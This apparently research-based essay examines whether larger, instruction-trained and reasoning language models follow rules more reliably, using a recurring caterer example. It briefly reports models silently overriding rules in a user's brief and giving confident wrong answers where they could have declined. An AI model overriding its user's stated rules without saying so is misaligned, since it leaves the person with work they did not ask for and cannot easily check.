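In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus agreed that newer models were more likely to answer any given example correctly. But he thought they still had no understanding of the physical and social world, so anyone could find new failures of the same general kind. His collaborator Ernest Davis pointed out that Alexander had retested only prompts that the old model got wrong, so he couldn't have noticed any that the new one did worse on. Across their full set of questions, Davis found that the new model improved less than Alexander's retest suggested and did worse on some questions.

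Retesting only the failed prompts also exaggerates the gains. If a model gets each prompt right half the time at random, rerunning the same model on the prompts it failed will produce about half correct answers.

The improvement may not have come from size either. Marcus identified the newer model as InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) lists the instruction-trained versions at 175 billion parameters, the same as the largest original GPT-3. If those figures are right, the later training probably contributed more to the improvement than size did.

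Alexander also bet a commenter called Vitor $100 that image generators would learn to follow complicated prompts by June 2025. They chose five prompts, one of which asked for a stained-glass picture of a woman with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. Alexander would win if, for three of the five prompts, a model got every detail right in at least one of ten images.

Alexander reports in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* that the best models of June 2022 got none of the bet's five image prompts right. That September he declared victory, counting three as correct, but outside graders accepted only one. They accepted two in January 2024. In June 2025, GPT-4o got all five right on the first try, and the judge agreed that he had won.

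In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted the result but denied that success on five prompts showed a general ability. The prompts had been public for three years, so they could have been in the training data. He asked GPT-4o to draw five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person and a bear with three heads, and it failed four times in a row. Alexander replied in *Open Thread 390* that GPT-4o also succeeded on other prompts of similar difficulty. In one example from Marcus's own post, GPT-4o correctly drew a nightclub scene of a scientist with a basketball balanced on a frisbee. Memorising the five prompts therefore can't explain the whole improvement.

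Marcus and Alexander both expect newer models to fail on longer prompts than older ones did, but they disagree about whether that counts as solving the problem. In 2022, Marcus allowed that breaking GPT-4 might take "three paragraphs in a prompt rather than one". In 2025, Alexander found that GPT-4o still failed when he asked for a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper with a given headline, and a raven holding a key. In *Three years on, ChatGPT still isn't what it was cracked up to be*, Marcus says that models have become quantitatively better while the core problems remain. He predicts that failures like the one on the stage will still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

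He may well be right, but the caterer only needs the model to follow a two-page brief. A model that doesn't fail until ten pages would serve her well.

### What size does by itself

Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, tested five sizes of Qwen3 on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with rules that a program can check, such as an exact word count or a ban on commas. The table gives the share of prompts for which the model followed every rule.

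| Parameters | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 62.5% | 59.0% |
| 4 billion | 73.0% | 70.6% |
| 8 billion | 75.1% | 73.8% |
| 14 billion | 76.5% | 76.0% |
| 32 billion | 76.2% | 73.9% |

With thinking turned off, going from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters added more than ten points, while a further eightfold increase added only three. This suggests that larger models in this family break fewer rules, but that the gains shrink quickly as size increases. All five models are small by 2026 standards, so the levelling-off may not apply to much larger ones.

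Larger models also give more consistent answers. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) compared six Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on reworded versions of the same questions. It found that the larger models were more accurate and changed their answers less often. Thinking improved both measures, although many answers still changed with the wording.

The improvement from older to newer models is much larger than the difference between Qwen3 sizes. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, found that GPT-5 passed 95.9% of IFEval. They then wrote ten variants of each prompt by changing the wording, adding a harmless extra rule or altering a detail such as the word count. A model succeeded only if it passed all ten. GPT-5 lost 18.3% of its score, falling to about 78%, while a 2023 version of GPT-3.5 lost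 54.7%.

Much of the drop is to be expected from any model that makes some errors, though Dong and colleagues treat it as a sign that models are sensitive to small changes in a prompt. A model that passed each variant 95.9% of the time, independently, would pass all ten only 66% of the time. GPT-5 passed all ten more often than that, so its failures must have been concentrated on certain prompts. Consistency across variants would help the caterer if she reused her brief for other events, changing only the numbers and the dishes.

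### Tasks on which larger models did worse

Larger models don't always make fewer errors. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest for tasks on which larger models did worse than smaller ones. The contest drew 99 entries and gave prizes to 11. People agreed with the official answers at least 98% of the time, so the tasks were not hard for them.

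In Memo Trap, one of the winners, the model must write a quote that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in the word "heavy". Larger models were more likely to write "fonder". The instruction conflicts with a familiar phrase, and larger models have learned that phrase better. Something similar may have happened with the caterer's walnuts. In NeQA, another task, which inserted the word "not" into ordinary questions, many larger models answered as if the word weren't there.

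Training on instructions didn't always help. In Resisting Correction, the model must copy a sentence exactly, including a spelling mistake. Larger models tended to correct the mistake, and this tendency grew faster with size in two series of models trained to be helpful or follow instructions.

Most of these trends did not continue in larger models. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran the 11 tasks on Google's PaLM models. The largest had 540 billion parameters and used about five times the training computation of any model in the contest. As model size increased, performance still declined on four tasks, fell and then recovered on six, and rose throughout on one. With one worked example in the prompt, none of those four tasks showed a steady decline.

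Wei and colleagues speculate that each task contains an easier task that leads to the wrong answer. In NeQA, the easier task is to answer the question without the "not". A small model can do neither task and answers at random. A medium-sized model does the easier one and is reliably wrong, while a large enough model takes the "not" into account. This would explain the recovery, which was often slight. On several tasks, the largest PaLM model did no better than the smallest.

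GPT-4 was nearly perfect on Modus Tollens, a logic task on which most earlier model families had become much less accurate as they grew. But on Memo Trap, it scored below chance and below every GPT-3 model.

By 2025, the contest's tasks had mostly stopped causing trouble for reasoning models. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini on nine of them with different amounts of reasoning. Scores mostly rose or stayed level as reasoning increased, and all three models stayed above 98% on Modus Tollens. Memo Trap was again an exception, because turning reasoning on lowered Claude's score, although more reasoning helped the two OpenAI models. Scale therefore seems to reduce faulty logic more predictably than it reduces the strong habits that make a rule hard to keep.

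### Errors on easy questions

Zhou and colleagues tested whether scaling up a model produces a range of easy tasks on which it never fails. They tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, the newest from 2023. The tasks were additions, anagrams, geography and science questions, and practical tasks such as rearranging a schedule. Each task came in 15 wordings, and the difficulty ratings reflected how hard people expected to find the tasks.

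Larger models and those with more training gave more correct answers, but Zhou and colleagues found errors at almost every level of difficulty. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard questions, and no LLaMA model got 60% of the easiest questions right. This makes checking harder, because a user can't assume that the easy parts of a reply are correct. The caterer, for example, might check an unfamiliar recipe closely but not check the addition.

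The claim in the study's title that models became less reliable refers partly to a change in how they fail. Zhou and colleagues sorted replies into correct, incorrect and avoidant, where an avoidant reply gives no answer. By GPT-4, avoidant replies had almost disappeared, and wrong answers had replaced many of them. Later training was part of the reason, since the chat versions of LLaMA and BLOOM avoided far fewer questions and gave many more wrong answers than the raw models. Among the raw models, those trained with more computation gave more right answers but also more wrong ones.

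Much of the avoidance in raw models consisted of text that didn't respond to the question, so the decline in avoidance isn't quite a loss of caution. But a user can see at once that such a reply is useless, while a plausible wrong answer is harder to spot. In Zhou and colleagues' study, people asked to check replies often accepted wrong ones.

The study left out models with advanced reasoning methods, and no one seems to have repeated it in full on models from 2026. Zhou and colleagues did collect dozens of similar failures from o1-preview, o1-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. These examples show that the problem still occurred in the first reasoning models, but they can't show how common it was because they were selected.

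*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) removed mislabelled and ambiguous questions from well-known tests that models had supposedly mastered. These questions had caused most of the apparent errors on most of the original tests, so the models were better than their scores suggested. Yet almost every model still made real mistakes on almost every cleaned test. The strongest models of 2026 have reached the human average on SimpleBench, but they still aren't fully consistent on elementary questions.

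### What thinking improves and what it harms

Thinking has the clearest benefit in long chains of simple steps, as Sinha's tests showed. Its effect on rules depends on the rule.

In the Qwen3 table above, thinking lowered the all-rules rate at every size, by 0.6 to 3.5 points. Thinking switched 10% to 20% of prompts from pass to fail or from fail to pass, but these changes partly cancelled out in the averages. It raised compliance by 5.3 points on rules that require counting or coordinating a whole reply, and lowered it by 8.5 points on rules about exact form, which a single stray character can break.

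Senthil Kumar grouped the rules after seeing these results, so the groups were bound to differ in Qwen3. The pattern also appeared in four Hunyuan models from Tencent, which were not used to form the groups. With thinking, they gained 11 to 20 points on counting and structure and lost 5 to 10 on exact form. Overall, thinking helped three of the four models and made no difference to the other.

Much of the problem came from longer replies. When Senthil Kumar compared only Qwen3 replies of similar length, the loss on exact form shrank to about two points. That comparison excludes the replies that thinking changed most, so it may understate the harm. *When Thinking Fails* (2025), which also examined IFEval replies, investigates another possible cause, that thinking draws the model's attention away from the rules.

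Task difficulty matters too. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) asked models to solve problems and answer in a given language. As the problems became harder, models without thinking still kept to the required language fairly well, but thinking models used it less and less often. Letting two small thinking models reason in any language didn't solve this. On the hardest problems, one used the required language less than 90% of the time in six of eight languages, and the other did so in seven.

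Thinking can even lead a model to get a question wrong that it would otherwise get right. Gema and colleagues gave models simple counting questions with irrelevant probabilities added. For example, they told a model that it had a board game and a video game, then asked how many games there were. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right without thinking, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as its thinking grew longer. In one reply it multiplied an irrelevant 13 by 2 and answered 26.

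With five irrelevant statements, DeepSeek-R1 was right in about 70% of its shortest attempts and 30% of its longest. That comparison is less convincing, because a model that is already going wrong may think for longer as a result. When Gema and colleagues set the amount of thinking, R1 didn't show the same decline. Still, the Claude result is relevant to the caterer, whose prompt contains many numbers that are irrelevant to a given question.

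More thinking doesn't prevent failures on longer tasks, either. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that thinking models failed consistently when researchers at Google DeepMind increased the amount of work in easy problems without making any step harder. The failures came from shortcuts, mistakes in intermediate steps and trouble with long contexts. The models also failed on famous puzzles altered to make the answer trivial.

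Models are especially bad at following rules about their own thinking. *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested six open thinking models on 300 questions, each with a rule such as a word limit, a ban on commas or a required language. On average, the models followed the rule 57.3% of the time when it applied to the answer, but 15.6% of the time when it applied to the thinking. The best model followed rules about its thinking 25.0% of the time.

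Some of that compliance was probably accidental. Kwon and colleagues set the word limits so that a model that ignored them would still meet them about one time in five. No model ever wrote its reasoning in JSON or entirely in capitals when told to, even though the models ranged from 14 to 671 billion parameters, so greater size did not fix the problem. DeepSeek-R1 did always reason in the required language. Training on examples of compliant reasoning raised one model's score from 11% to 27%.

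A likely reason is that developers reward these models mainly for their final answers. If so, models that learn to follow rules in their answers don't automatically follow them in text that training doesn't directly reward. The caterer reads only the finished plan, so a comma in the thinking does her no harm. Ignoring an instruction to check each recipe for nuts before writing it would matter more, but Kwon and colleagues tested only rules about form and language. They also didn't test closed models, because the companies don't release the full thinking.

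Software can also spend more computation on an answer without making the model think longer, by having it write several replies, checking them and keeping one that passes. Dong and colleagues found that this worked better than the other remedies they tried, and that it made a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters more reliable than Llama 3.3 70B. The method depends on a good check, which is easy to write for a word limit but much harder to write for a reply about leek soup.

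### Whether models improve faster than tasks grow

The best evidence of progress on whole jobs comes from the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark that gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) reported that the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. Thirteen months later, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

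To succeed, an agent has to follow the client's brief, carry out many steps and fill in what the brief leaves out. A success therefore means that the judges noticed no forgotten rule or wrong total that made the work worse than a professional's. They could easily miss the kind of silent override that AlShikh found most often in the two Claude models.

Failed projects are weaker evidence about whether agents follow the brief. A project can also fall short because an agent draws badly or can't handle a type of file, and the score doesn't separate these problems from ignoring the brief. New skills could therefore account for much of the rise in scores. The newer agents also differ from the older ones in all three kinds of scale, so we can't tell from the index which of them helped.

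The index also doesn't show whether models are improving faster than users lengthen their tasks, because it measures progress on a given kind of job. Suppose the caterer's prompt has 80 rules and the model keeps each one 99% of the time. By the earlier arithmetic, 45% of its plans will follow them all. If a new model keeps each rule 99.9% of the time, that rises to 92%. But if she then gives it ten events at once, with 800 rules, the share falls back to 45%, even though the new model breaks each rule a tenth as often.

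People's tasks have grown from prompts of a page or two in 2023 to agent jobs lasting a day or more, but nobody seems to have measured how quickly they are growing. On the easiest kind of rule, models have probably improved faster than tasks have grown, judging by Arize's rerun of the keyword test. No comparable series of results exists for rules that interact, such as Eliav's. People can expect fewer failures from newer models if their tasks stay the same, but may see little change if they always give a model as much as it can handle.

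The table combines these results with those on particular failures. "Falls" means that researchers measured a decline, sometimes only in small or older models. "Unknown" usually means that nobody has varied that kind of scale by itself. The last column compares newer or stronger models with others, so it mixes all three kinds of scale.

| Failure | More parameters and data | More training on instructions and rewards | More thinking per answer | Newer or stronger models |
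|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking a rule in a short prompt | Falls, then levels off | Falls for rules the training covers | Falls for counting and structure, rises for exact form | Falls |
| Missing one of many rules | Unknown | Unknown | Falls | Falls |
| Losing a rule over a long text | Falls in small models | Unknown | Unknown | Probably falls |
| Following a strong habit instead of a rule | Often rises, then falls | Does not fall in one test | Mostly falls | Mixed |
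| Silently overriding a rule | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Does not fall |
| Slipping in a long series of simple steps | Falls | Unknown | Falls | Falls |
| Making more errors after its own errors | Does not fall | Unknown | Falls | Unknown |
| Getting a short, easy question wrong | Falls, but persists | Falls, but persists | Mostly falls, rises with some distractions | Falls |
| Missing an unspecified detail | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Falls |
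| Answering when it should ask or decline | Does not fall | Rises with ordinary chat training, falls with targeted training | Unknown | Unknown |
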